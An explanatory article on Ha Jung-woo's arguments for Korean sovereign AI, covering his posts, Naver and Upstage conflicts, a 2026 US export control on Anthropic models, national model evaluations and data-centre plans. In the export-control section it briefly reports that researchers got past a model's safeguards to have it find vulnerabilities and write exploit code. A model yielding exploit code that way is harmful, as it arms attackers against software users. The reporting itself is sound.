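# Ha Jung-woo's public views on AI, sovereignty and Korea's place in the AI race

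## Ha Jung-woo's career and his case for Korean AI before he took office

Ha Jung-woo (하정우) is a South Korean computer scientist and official who argues that his country has to build large AI models of its own and not rely on foreign ones. He first made the case as a research head at Naver, South Korea's largest internet company. From June 2025 he made it inside the president's office, and since 31 August 2026 he has been standing vice chair of the National AI Strategy Council, the presidential council that coordinates AI policy across ministries. His name for the goal is sovereign AI, meaning a country's ability to build and run AI under its own control. That definition has widened over time. In his Naver years it meant mainly AI that understands a country's own language, culture and values. (A Korean film actor has the same name.)

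### Career and posts

Ha earned his three computer science degrees at Seoul National University. He worked at Naver from 2015 to 2025, where he ran the AI Lab and led work on HyperCLOVA X, the company's large Korean language model, according to a biography from Stanford's US-Asia Technology Management Center in *Toward Asia's AI Capital* (2025). He also advised the state for much of that time. The cover of his April 2024 slide deck, *초거대AI가 불러온 대변화와 우리의 대응전략* (roughly, "The great change brought by hyperscale AI and our response"), lists him as head of Naver's Future AI Center and Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center. It also lists him as chair of the AI and data division of the presidential Digital Platform Government Committee, leader of a task force on large-scale AI for the public sector, and member of a science ministry committee on strategic technologies.

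President Lee Jae-myung named Ha the first senior secretary for AI on 15 June 2025, two weeks after taking office. *South Korea names first presidential AI secretary, signals shift toward sovereign AI* (Lee, 2025) tied the new post to the government's goal of making the country one of the world's top three AI powers. The senior secretary handles investment and policy for AI infrastructure and reports to the president's chief of staff for policy (The Korea Times, 2025). As an aide, he can shape what the president asks for and press ministries to deliver it, but the ministries carry out the policy. Ha made the same point in a book published two weeks after his appointment, writing that presidential secretaries "are only assistants".

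He resigned in April 2026 to run for the National Assembly in a Busan by-election, and on 3 June he lost to Han Dong-hoon, an independent and former justice minister. He returned at the end of August in a different role, as vice chair of the council. *하정우 "미토스 이후 AI 안보 중요성 더 커져⋯정책 설계 넘어 성과 내야"* (Choi and Ahn, iNews24, 2026) reports that Ha said at his first press conference that the council sets strategy and settles disputes between ministries, and that it now has to produce results the public can feel. So the vice chair can broker across the whole government, though he still runs no ministry. He shares the rank of vice chair with the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, who kept the council going during his absence. Some critics saw his return as a revolving door. Ha's answer, quoted in the headline of Edaily's *"회전문 비판, 성과로 불식"…하정우 "부산서의 경험 AI 정책 자산"* (2026), was that results would dispel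 the criticism and that his time in Busan was an asset for AI policy.

### What a large model is made of

Ha's argument depends on who trains AI models and what data they use. A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. In the 2024 slides, Ha compared this process to cooking. Pre-training, in which the model learns from hundreds of billions to trillions of words, is like making the broth. Fine-tuning is the actual cooking, in which a few thousand to tens of thousands of good examples turn the general model into, say, a finance model. Ha noted that this stage needs partners who know the field. In the third stage, the model is put into use and users' feedback guides further training.

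Most large models train and run on GPUs, chips whose market Nvidia dominates. Models read and write text, code and other data in small units called tokens, and providers measure and price usage by the token. A foundation model need not be a frontier model, which is one that ranks among the most capable in the world at a given time. HyperCLOVA, Naver's 2021 model, had 204 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3, and Ha's slides describe Naver as a "Global Top-3 Pioneer" because of this model. By 2024 the comparison was less flattering, as his chart of English conversation skill compared Naver's newer model with GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 when GPT-4 was already a year old.

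### Why Korea should build its own

Ha began with the economy, presenting AI in his slides as a game changer for every technology and industry. For figures he relied on consultants, chiefly McKinsey, which estimated that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion to the world economy. About three quarters of that would come from customer operations, marketing and sales, software engineering and research. In Korea, he argued, manufacturers could use the technology in product design, maintenance, quality control and supply chains, and robots that reason with generative AI could maintain output as the population shrinks. On another slide, he complained that "we" were failing to keep up with the times a year after ChatGPT's release.

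This is a good reason to use AI, but not yet a reason to choose a Korean model over an American one. A Korean factory could get the same gains from a rented model, and McKinsey's estimate doesn't depend on who built the model.

*AI War* is a book-length dialogue between Ha and Han Sang-ki, a researcher who specialised in AI in the 1980s. Asia Economy's *AI Battle Among Meta, Google, and Amazon... What About Korea?* named HanbitBiz as the publisher, and Librairie Coréenne's *AI war* listing gives the date as 17 July 2023. Ha and Han expected chatbots to become the "main gate" through which people reach every other online service. OpenAI had just launched plug-ins, add-ons that let ChatGPT operate other companies' services, and the two men thought such a system would swallow personal data like a black hole. In their view, a country without its own large model and a domestic ecosystem around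 it would lose control of its citizens' data. The worry is reasonable, but it supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Control of data depends on where a model runs and under whose law, and a foreign model whose weights (its trained parameters) are public can run on servers in Seoul.

Ha's other reason is cultural, and he drew it as a loop. A model learns knowledge, history, values and social norms from its training data, so if most of that data comes from the English-speaking world, the model picks up that world's slant. His example was the sea between Korea and Japan, which Koreans call the East Sea and foreign models tended to call the Sea of Japan. Users who see slanted content day after day then write the text that trains the next model, and the slant deepens. The slide presents sovereign AI as a way to prevent cultural dependence on top of technological and economic dependence, and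 to keep AI diverse worldwide. In 2025, BizHankook's *Naver Cloud Center Head Ha Jung-woo Appointed as Senior Presidential Secretary* described the idea similarly, as AI that a nation develops and runs itself and that reflects its language, culture, institutions and values. It also reported that Ha saw the strategy as a potential answer to the "neo-imperialism of the digital age".

The first half of the loop is easy to believe, since anyone could check what a chatbot called the sea. The second half is a hypothesis. Ha drew the feedback from slanted users to slanted models as a diagram but gave no measurement of its size. His remedy is also open to question. By his own cooking analogy, a modest number of good examples can change what a general model does, so Korea could perhaps buy the general model, the broth in his analogy, and adapt it at home. Ha clearly felt the pressure of this. Meta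 released Llama 3, whose weights anyone could download, the night before he finished the deck, and he added it with the note "last night" and a crying face.

*AI War 2.0*, the 2025 sequel that Ha again wrote with Han, points out that companies releasing "open source" models usually publish the weights and perhaps some code, which is much less than traditional open-source software offers. It warns that executives who don't see the difference too easily assume they can just build on top of these models. That is a fair warning about cost and transparency, but it doesn't show that a Korean firm with the weights would fail to teach the model about the East Sea. The firm can't, however, make Meta release the next version, and this kind of dependence became central to the wider definition of sovereign AI that Ha later adopted.

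### From early lead to national plan

In 2023 Ha and Han were fairly confident about Korea's position. They put the country between sixth and tenth in AI overall, citing Stanford's annual report and a British index that ranked it seventh in 2022. They placed it in the top two or three for very large models, reasoning that only the United States, China, South Korea and Israel had such models and that Israel lacked an ecosystem around its own. That ranking reflects how early a country built large models more than how good they were. It was also soon out of date. *AI War* stated that no European country had its own large language model, but the sequel two years later had a section on the French developer Mistral.

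Ha's tone had changed by 28 August 2024, when he warned in an MLex interview, *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says* (2024), that Korea had started early but risked losing the race. Countries outside the US and China were catching up with support packages worth billions of dollars. He also advised the government and parliament to focus on narrower laws that promote AI and educate users, rather than on a single comprehensive law. *AI War 2.0* adds domestic reasons for concern. Korea ranked third in the world for computer vision papers, but few Korean papers had much industrial impact. Most of the best new PhDs left, largely for the United States, where they could get GPUs, better pay and strong colleagues.

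*AI War* argued in general terms that Seoul couldn't direct companies as Beijing does, but should back them more aggressively, as a "single team", to win business in places like the Middle East. The 2024 slides put this in geopolitical terms, punning on the Chinese characters for "land" and "knowledge", both read *ji* in Korean, to turn the politics of land into the politics of knowledge. Ha was more specific a few days before his appointment, when he wrote on Facebook that Korea should lead a coalition of middle powers worried about technological dependence. In lectures from the same period, he wanted the state to secure AI chips and supply them to Korean firms, which would release their models as open source in return.

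*AI War 2.0* turned this into a programme. The book appeared on 30 June 2025, by which time Ha was in office, though he had written it while still at Naver. Librairie Coréenne's *AI War 2.0* page quotes its largest claim: if artificial general intelligence arrives within three to five years, a country that secures it alone will outweigh a nuclear-armed state. (The authors follow OpenAI in taking the final stage of such AI to be a system that can do the work of a whole organisation.) The main proposals, as the Korea Economic Daily's *AI Chief Secretary Ha Jung-woo stresses in his book* set them out, were these:

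- A Ministry of AI and Digital Innovation with power over its own planning and budget, which would oversee how every other ministry adopts AI.
- An AI data centre, built by state and industry together and operated by private companies, as the way to secure 500,000 advanced AI chips by 2030.
- A National Superintelligence Research Institute, where top researchers would work on nothing but general intelligence.
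- A defence AI fund worth 20% of the military research budget, along with a corps of specialist AI officers.

The government has adopted some parts of the programme more fully than others. It did not create the ministry. It gave the science minister the additional rank of deputy prime minister, a step Ha had dismissed in the book as meaningless without real authority, and left coordination to the council where he now works. The council is pushing data centres as one of three national "megaprojects", along with semiconductors and physical AI (AI that controls robots, vehicles and machines). The new administration initially pledged 50,000 GPUs, a tenth of the book's target. It has gone furthest in carrying out Ha's proposal that the state supply Korean developers with computing power. The national foundation model project funds competing Korean teams and gives them computing power and data.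 The research institute and the defence fund are not among the megaprojects, although a fund within the military budget might not be listed there anyway.

### Naver's interest in the argument

Ha was open about Naver's commercial interest in sovereign AI. He told MLex that the company was promoting the concept as a business model and had already won contracts from countries worried about depending on superpowers. The April 2024 deck begins with cultural dependence, then presents Naver's product range, a step-by-step guide for corporate customers and a plan to expand abroad with sovereign AI. Its cover slide names Ha as chair of a presidential committee's AI division.

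In the 2024 Asia Economy interview *Niche Strategy Is the Solution to Capital Disadvantage*, Kim Myung-joo, president of the International Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, called sovereign AI the right approach for a company that can't match OpenAI or Microsoft in size. Kim said Naver would not dislodge the world's top models, but it could win customers in the Middle East, Asia and Africa who didn't want to rely on them, provided its own model was good enough. But Kim was "somewhat uncomfortable" that Naver was leading the discussion instead of the government, because it could sound like a request for help. Kim also warned that if Naver alone survived on state support, Korea would end up with a domestic monopoly, and wanted the state to back consortia instead of particular companies.

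Ha's commercial motive is a reason to give his word less weight on points outsiders can't easily check, such as how much better a home-trained model serves Koreans than an adapted foreign one. It doesn't make his argument false, but it may help explain why he gave so little attention to the cheaper option of adapting foreign models.

BizHankook reported that Ha answered the worry about favouritism by arguing that if the state owns the GPUs, it can guarantee fair distribution and transparent use. The "national champion" firms would share their results as open source. This answers part of Kim's objection, because public ownership lets the government attach conditions. In August 2025 the government chose five operators, rather than a single favourite, for the national foundation model project: Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage.

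The choice of Upstage caused Ha trouble. He had advised the company on AI education from 2021, with Naver's approval, and received 10,000 shares that would vest over six years. By Upstage's account in Asia Economy, 5,556 had vested by the time he took office and went into a blind trust run by an independent manager. He returned the other 4,444 to Upstage's chief executive at their face value of 100 won each. According to DigitalToday, the government selected Upstage on 4 August 2025 and Ha returned the shares on 11 August, when common stock was trading privately at around 70,000 won. Han Dong-hoon called it a serious conflict of interest throughout the by-election campaign, and a lawyer close to Han suggested that the chief executive might be holding the shares for Ha to reclaim later, as The Korea Times reported in *Upstage faces IPO uncertainty amid ex-presidential secretary's shareholding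 controversy*. Upstage replied that the contract reserves returned shares for recruiting and paying staff. Ha's campaign called the allegations groundless and said nobody had followed the rules more strictly.

The dates show that Ha had a financial interest in a bidder while he was the president's AI aide, but not that he influenced the selection. He returned the shares within the legal deadline. Senior officials with stocks worth more than 30 million won have two months to sell them or put them in a blind trust, according to The Korea Times (2025). That report was about Han Seong-sook, a former Naver chief executive who chose to sell a Naver stake worth 2.3 billion won when she became a minister. The same rule applied to any Naver stock Ha owned. The statements from Upstage and his campaign cover only the Upstage shares, so they don't establish whether he held Naver stock or what he did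 with it.

By June 2026 President Lee had nominated another former Naver executive, Han Seong-sook, for prime minister, and a third was running the culture ministry. Lee and Yoon (2026) reported in *The 'Naver Group' Emerges as the Core of the National AI Strategy* that a political scientist at Seoul National University and the head of the Startup Growth Institute supported the appointments. Ahn Jeong-sang of Chung-Ang University was more wary and urged the government to balance its policy by consulting a wider range of experts.

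## National AI models and the fear of losing access to foreign ones

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the world's most capable AI models, which the American developer Anthropic had released three days earlier. Ha has since based much of his case for Korean AI on the ban.

### The export control of June 2026

An export control is a government restriction on supplying a technology to foreigners. This one was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence for any export or transfer of the models, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. It covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*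 (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and had been available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Ordinary Korean users therefore lost only Fable 5 in June, since they had never had access to Mythos 5.

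In his letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim Minpyo in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). The specific trigger was that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also trained a new filter to block the technique.

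On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, after 18 days, he wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to the letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of US organisations, while Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to its other partners, including foreign ones.

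### What Ha concluded from it

Ha was out of office when he took up the episode. On 18 July he told business leaders on Jeju island that states were moving to manage AI as a strategic asset, as they had once managed nuclear weapons. His example was the 18-day control, as Financial News reported in *하정우 "AI, 핵무기처럼 전략자산화"* (2026). He returned to the subject on 31 August, at his first press conference as vice chair. There he warned that countries with poorer access to the best models could fall behind the others, according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*. Put together, the two appearances give this argument:

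1. Governments will restrict the strongest models again, because those models are becoming so good at hacking.
2. Unequal access to intelligence turns into unequal competitiveness in nearly every industry.
3. Korea must therefore be able to build at least one competitive model of its own and keep chasing the frontier.

The prediction of more restrictions looks sound. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request. The government did not need an export control to achieve this. The legal basis for the June order is weaker. Mayer Brown says the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and had advised three times since 2009 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued, and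 a court could make a similar order harder to issue. Congress could make it easier by passing a pending bill that would give the department explicit power over remote access.

The claim about industry needs more support than Ha has given it. In a keynote on 2 September, he pointed to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions across many disciplines. He said the best models scored under 10 out of 100 when it appeared in late 2024 and now reached 50 to 60, according to Choi (2026), in *하정우, "AI 데이터센터는 토큰 공장"⋯소버린 AI '전력'까지 넓혔다*. Anthropic has since reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, working with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). A country stuck with last year's model would clearly be using a much weaker one, but exam scores don't measure how much a shipyard or a bank would lose as a result.

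June 2026 is also an awkward example of unequal access, because Anthropic shut everyone out. For the first two weeks, Korean and American companies were in the same position, and both could still use Anthropic's older models. Simply having a Korean model would not have helped unless it was better than those older models and everything else still on sale. Mythos 5 supports Ha's argument better, since some American defenders regained access while foreign ones waited.

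The government's first response was narrower than Ha's conclusion. On 16 July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced a plan to produce a cybersecurity model by the end of the year by training existing Korean models on security data. According to analysts cited in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026), Korea would have to close a persistent gap in software, computing capacity and large-scale training to build a true frontier model.

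The nuclear comparison fits how Washington behaved in June, but it leaves out commerce. American developers make money by selling access abroad, so unlike warhead makers, they have a reason to fight restrictions. A Korean model trained on American GPUs would also still depend on a product that Washington can control.

### From Korean language to the full stack

Ha answers this last problem with a wider definition of sovereign AI. In Jeju he said it meant taking the lead in as many parts of the system as possible, not simply making AI that is good at Korean. He listed the parts as electricity, semiconductors, GPUs, data centres, data, core technology and applications. In September he added that Korea can't do everything itself, so it should develop the capabilities it can and fill the gaps with global partners, on its own initiative. He called this the definition of sovereign AI.

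This standard is more realistic than self-sufficiency, but it is also harder to fail, because almost any investment, from a power line to a chatbot, counts towards sovereignty. It also weakens the link between sovereignty and a home-grown frontier model, because if partners may fill gaps, Korea could get its model from one of them. Ha therefore needs the fear of losing access to foreign models to explain why this layer in particular has to be Korean.

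### The national foundation model project

The state has tried to build such models through the national foundation model project, or Dokpamo, which drops some of the competing teams at each evaluation. Public funding for the eventual winner exceeds 200 billion won (roughly $150 million), including data, GPU rental and salaries, according to the AI policy specialist Merve Hickok in 헤럴드경제 (Herald Business).

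In January 2026 the government eliminated two of the original five teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI. Ha was still senior secretary, so the result counts against the suspicion that he would protect Naver Cloud, his old employer. The government then drew criticism by changing its rules to admit an extra team. It chose the start-up Motif Technologies (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

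On 18 August the science ministry dropped Motif after one round and kept SK Telecom, Upstage and LG AI Research. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and user ratings for 25, and the users included a panel of 200 citizens, according to 뉴스토마토's *모티프, 독파모 2차 평가서 탈락…LG·SKT·업스테이지 생존* (2026). Motif accepted the result at first but objected nine days later, though it did not want to enter the third round, Yoo (2026) reported in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*.

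Its complaint was about the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests run by a private company in San Francisco. Motif 3 had by far the best score of the four but came last overall. The ministry published the full scores that evening. The last column below is a recalculation, explained underneath.

| Team | Index score (of 100) | Official total | Total if the best index score earned all 25 points |
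|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 70.6 | 80.5 |
| Upstage | 37 | 69.9 | 80.3 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| Motif | 47 | 65.8 | 78.9 |

Motif said the scoring formula had reduced its 16-point lead over LG to about four points. Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, defended the reduction in *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (2026) as a sensible correction for an uncertain measure. But the lead shrank simply because the index was worth 25 of the 100 points, and a quarter of 16 is four. Motif's 11.9 points are likewise a quarter of its exact score, 47.4.

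But the choice of scale did matter. If the ministry had given the top scorer the full 25 points and the others a proportional share, Motif would have finished third and LG would have been eliminated. A design this sensitive can't reliably separate the third-best Korean model from the fourth.

That doesn't mean Motif was wronged. The index tests only English text, and Motif came last on the Korean state agency's own benchmark and with both the experts and the users. AfterQuery, an American company that finds models' weak spots on benchmarks and supplies data to fix them, had announced that it was the model's "sole data partner". Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, told Seo (2026), in *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변*, that the data was used to improve the model at agent tasks (multi-step jobs done with tools) and that any rise in scores resulted from that. Lee Seung-hyun noted that nobody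 had established any cheating. He also criticized the ministry for letting ten experts' written opinions decide 35 points, which he considered a thin and unrepeatable basis, and wanted measured success rates on real tasks instead.

Bae conceded on 27 August that an evaluation system a year and a half old might no longer suit a field that changes every three to six months. According to Seo (2026), in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*, his ministry plans to use a "moving target" agreed with the companies for the third round. This keeps the evaluation current, but it also gives the companies a say in how they are evaluated.

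Ha avoided taking sides over Motif. On 31 August he said the question was bigger than whether one company had done well or badly, and that the government should ask whether the project's format was still valid. On 8 September he went further, saying both the first and second evaluations had shown shortcomings. Ahn (2026) reports in *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"* that he promised the ministry and the council's experts would improve the methods together.

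At an AI trade fair in Seoul on 6 October, Ha said that test scores were not enough and suggested that evaluators could also look at how often developers around the world choose a Korean model when they build agents and services. He wanted teams to supply the software that connects a model to real work, as well as small versions distilled from their large models, which are expensive for companies to run on their own servers. He stressed that this was a personal proposal and not government policy (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "독파모, 시험 점수 넘어 실제 선택받는 모델 돼야"*).

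Developers' choices are harder to fake than a benchmark score, though a company could still raise usage by giving tokens away. The larger problem is that Ha wants the project to provide both insurance against a foreign cut-off and a successful product. As insurance, a Korean model can be worth paying for even if few people use it in normal times, but as a product it would then have failed. The ministry has mixed the two aims from the start, which partly explains why a strong benchmark score and poor user ratings led to such a bitter argument.

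The government now intends to separate them, at least in part. It will continue the project as planned with the three remaining teams and run a new frontier AI project alongside it, aimed at world-leading technology. In October, Ha expected the ministry to settle the details after the parliamentary audit. So far the competition has produced several respectable Korean models but no frontier model. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 in November. Comparing this with Motif's 47 gives only a rough idea of the gap, because Artificial Analysis had revised its index since the summer, but none of the three remaining teams had reached 40.

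### Would foreign open models be enough?

After the first eliminations, Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argued in 헤럴드경제 against the whole project. She said anyone can download an open model and run it on local servers, so sensitive data need not leave the country and no vendor can switch the model off. She put the best open models about a year behind the best closed ones, with the gap shrinking. A Korean frontier model, she argued, would need new money every year just to keep up. Korea could instead build a small, excellent model of its own language, law and culture, use it alongside the foreign ones, and spend the rest on efficiency and safety testing.

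She converted the 200 billion won into $73.5 billion, about 500 times too much, and then asked whether such a sum was necessary. The correct figure is about $150 million, which makes the project look much less extravagant. The rest of her argument doesn't depend on the mistake.

According to iNews24's transcript of the August press conference, Ha replied that people who think foreign open models are good enough have no need to develop frontier AI, but that a gap in access to intelligence becomes a gap in almost every industry. In other words, he thinks a year behind is too far behind. That may be true for some uses, especially cyber defence. But it also counts against his own programme, because a Korean model weaker than the best free foreign one does nothing to close the gap, and Ha hasn't shown that the project's models are stronger.

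He could give a better reply by citing China's draft export controls. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and on 16 October Beijing proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but it exempts technology already public through open-source releases and promises simplified licensing for open-source exports, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Korean companies could therefore keep what they have downloaded, but they couldn't count on getting the next version, because a Chinese official might have to approve it. If both Washington and Beijing can hold back new models, some ability to train one in Korea is worth having.

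Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cybersecurity, argued for domestic models in national security, chip design and cyber defence even if they can't compete with the leading ones. He gave the example of Samsung, which uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but keeps a small one of its own for sensitive designs (Nam, 2026, *Korea needs AI-ready ontology, should not end with developing models*). This is the most defensible case for a Korean model. It would also cost much less to carry out than Ha's, since it requires reliable models for particular jobs and no permanent place in the frontier race.

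### How the subsidy is supposed to end

Ha accepts that the state can't pay forever, and he gave a condition for ending subsidies but no date. On 8 September he said that no country outside the United States and China could compete in AI by leaving it to private companies. He said state and industry had to act as "one team", with the state providing laws, budgets and infrastructure while companies did the research and investment. He argued for steady policy by calling the period until at least 2030, his estimate of how long the race will stay open, a "golden time".

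Ha expects AI for Everyone (모두의 AI), a government programme meant to give the whole population access to Korean AI services, to bring in the first users. Vouchers could cover their fees at the start. Data from their use, excluding anything sensitive, would train better models, which would attract more users and new applications. According to Kim Dong-won (2026), in *"정부 지원 없이 돌아가야"…하정우 부위원장이 밝힌 'K-AI 자립' 구상*, Ha said the state could gradually withdraw once people valued a service enough to pay 2,000 to 3,000 won a month themselves.

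If 10 million people, about one Korean in five, paid 2,500 won a month, they would bring in 300 billion won a year, or about $220 million. That is more than the 200 billion won budgeted for the project's winner, so the plan looks feasible by that comparison. But the money would also have to cover the running of the service, and several companies might have to share it. Frontier-scale hardware is far more expensive. At an illustrative $30,000 each, the 50,000 GPUs the government initially pledged would cost $1.5 billion, nearly seven years of that income. Small subscriptions could support a decent national chatbot, but financing a frontier model would also require business customers or sales abroad.

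People may also take the free service and leave when the voucher runs out. Lee Jun-seok, an opposition member of parliament, thinks free chatbots are the wrong thing to fund. He told Nam's round table that ministries should organise their own data and rules into structures AI can use. His office had done this with 2.8 million procurement orders and found signs that 562.8 billion won might have been misused.

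Ha offered one figure for sales abroad. A company in the national project had put its model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models through one service, and users around the world had run 250 million tokens through the model. He presented this as evidence of real overseas users and suggested that the state give more support to companies that find them. Tokens are tiny, however, and at an illustrative price of one dollar per million, 250 million are worth $250. To match the income from those 10 million Korean subscribers, the company would have to sell almost 900,000 times as many.

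## Data centres, memory chips and the aim of third place

Ha's larger plan for earning money abroad depends on data centres. He set it out on 2 September 2026, in his first outside lecture as vice chair, at a forum on robots and physical AI at the National Assembly.

### The token factory

Ha calls an AI data centre a "token factory". It takes in electricity, water, GPUs and data, and its models produce tokens, which can be text, code or instructions for a robot's next movement. Choi reported Ha as saying that Korea would be on its way to becoming an "intelligence exporter" if it could supply the tokens that move robots and automate work in the world's shipyards and car factories.

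Others in Korea were already using similar language. Yoo Young-sang, who chairs the AI committee of the SK conglomerate, said on 2 July that the country should move from exporting semiconductors to exporting tokens (Jung, 2026, *유영상 SK AI위원장 "韓 반도체 넘어 '토큰' 수출국 돼야 AI 3강 가능해"*). SK makes memory chips and has a team in the national foundation model project, so it would profit at several stages of the plan.

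Ha's main concern about data centres is who runs them. He said that leasing Korean data centres to foreign technology companies would leave little of the value in Korea. *AI Should Be Designed to Alleviate Human Suffering Like Compassion* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) reports that he had made the same complaint on 21 July to staff of the Jogye Order, a Korean Buddhist order. He told them that local governments were competing for data centres by offering subsidised electricity and land, when it mattered more who used the computing power and for what.

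A rough calculation supports him. If each GPU draws two kilowatts, including cooling, costs $30,000 and lasts five years, a one-gigawatt centre holds 500,000 GPUs, which lose about $3 billion in value a year. At 180 won per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $1.2 billion a year. A foreign tenant that brings its own chips pays Korea for electricity and some rent, and keeps what it earns from the tokens. Much of the electricity money then goes abroad because Korea imports most of its fuel.

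A Korean operator would keep those earnings but would also have to pay for the chips. It would be better off only if its tokens sold for well above their cost. Ha noted in July that big technology companies are working to lower the price per token, according to Kim Geon-ho (2026), in *하정우 "우리가 가야 할 길은 부가가치가 큰 AIDC"*. He therefore wants Korea to make specialised tokens for manufacturing, shipbuilding and cars, which he expects to be worth more than general chatbot output.

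### What Ha wants built

In the keynote, Ha made these demands:

- Large data centres for training models, plus small and medium-sized modular ones near industrial estates, because robots need fast responses.
- Heavy investment in submarine cables, including direct routes across the Pacific. He compared Korea's present links to an unpaved road with one or two lanes.
- Electricity generated and used in the same region, backed by spending on power plants, the grid, storage and emergency supplies.
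- Data centres secured quickly, by 2029, so that Korea can attract AI demand from the United States and elsewhere.
- Conditions on operators in return for power, water, land, tax breaks and lighter rules. They would have to use Korean AI chips and servers, offer cheap computing to local schools, start-ups and research institutes, hire local people, reuse waste heat and help keep the local grid stable.

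Korean data centres are poorly suited to controlling the quick reactions of robots overseas by cable. Light in optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to travel from Seoul to Los Angeles and back, not counting computing time. If a robot in Ulsan needs a data centre nearby for such reactions, a robot in California can't rely on one in Ulsan. Korea could still sell tokens for slower work, such as planning a production line. Financial News reported that on Jeju in July Ha described another route, in which intelligence made in Korean data centres is loaded onto robots. That is easier to picture, but Korea would then mostly be shipping robots with good models inside rather than sending tokens by cable.

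Text tokens also need very little cable capacity. A trillion tokens a day, at four bytes each, would use less than half a gigabit per second, and a modern submarine cable carries tens of thousands of gigabits per second. Video from cameras and large training datasets need far more capacity than text. Speed, the risk of a cable being cut and the need to move video are therefore better reasons for new cables than the number of tokens Korea might sell.

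The 2029 deadline revives Ha's original problem, because the American demand he hopes to attract will come largely from the companies he doesn't want Korea merely to host. His answer is the list of conditions, but Korea can insist on them only while power and sites are hard to find elsewhere. A developer with a good offer from Japan or Malaysia could refuse to use Korean chips. The chip requirement is also the hardest condition to defend legally, since the Korea–US free trade agreement restricts either country from tying investment incentives to purchases of local goods. The agreement is more lenient about conditions on hiring, training and research.

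Ha admits that data centres employ few people, and the other conditions respond to that weakness. Cheap computing would help a local start-up, but the start-up could use it just as well from Seoul. Local hiring is easy to promise because a data centre needs few staff. Reusing waste heat works only where someone nearby needs warm water all year.

### GPUs, power and permits

The government announced its data-centre megaproject on 29 June 2026, according to 전자신문 (Electronic Times) in *대한민국 AI의 심장, AI 데이터센터* (2026). The plan is for 18.4 gigawatts of capacity at a cost of 550 trillion won (about $400 billion). A month after the announcement, Bae, the science minister, launched an industry alliance for the project and said Korea would supply tokens to the world.

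Korea has secured only a small part of the chips this would take. In December 2025 Ha said the government had bought 13,000 GPUs through a supplementary budget, which start-ups and universities would use through credits or vouchers from the first half of 2026. The Asia Business Daily reported that companies including Samsung, SK, Hyundai Motor and Naver had secured another 260,000, though Ha said the government couldn't tell them how to use these. At two kilowatts each, all 273,000 would use about 3% of the planned capacity.

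The most advanced foreign deal Ha described then was with the United Arab Emirates, which had proposed that Korea help develop four gigawatts of the five-gigawatt Stargate data centre there. The two governments had reached a broad agreement. Ha said that Korea's collaborations with BlackRock, OpenAI and Nvidia still had to become contracts and investments.

On 31 August 2026 Ha said the supply of GPUs and power was still insufficient, according to Financial News' *AI policy shifts from strategy to execution* (2026). He named data-centre permits, limits on data use and rules that hold back commercial AI among the most urgent regulatory problems. For power, he pointed to a national electricity plan that the government was still drafting and that would include transmission and distribution.

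Running at full load all year, 18.4 gigawatts of data centres would use about 160 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than a quarter of what South Korea uses now. Ha's preference for local generation makes sense because it reduces the need for long transmission lines. But data centres run around the clock, so even a region with plenty of solar power would need storage or the national grid at night. If the new supply comes late, households and factories will compete with data centres for electricity, and everyone else would be subsidising any cheap rates the data centres get.

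Ownership is a further difficulty. Ahn Jae-man, head of the AI infrastructure company VESSL AI, supports the plan but argued in *토큰 수출국이 되려면, 토큰 공장의 진짜 주인이어야* (2026) that the policy doesn't look closely enough at who owns and operates the chips. The centres will need several million GPUs, he wrote, and private and foreign operators will own most of them. He wants the government to award points in its support programmes for:

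- the share of chips that Korean companies own
- the number of people in Korea who actually run the machines
- how fully the operators use the equipment
- the use of Korean software.

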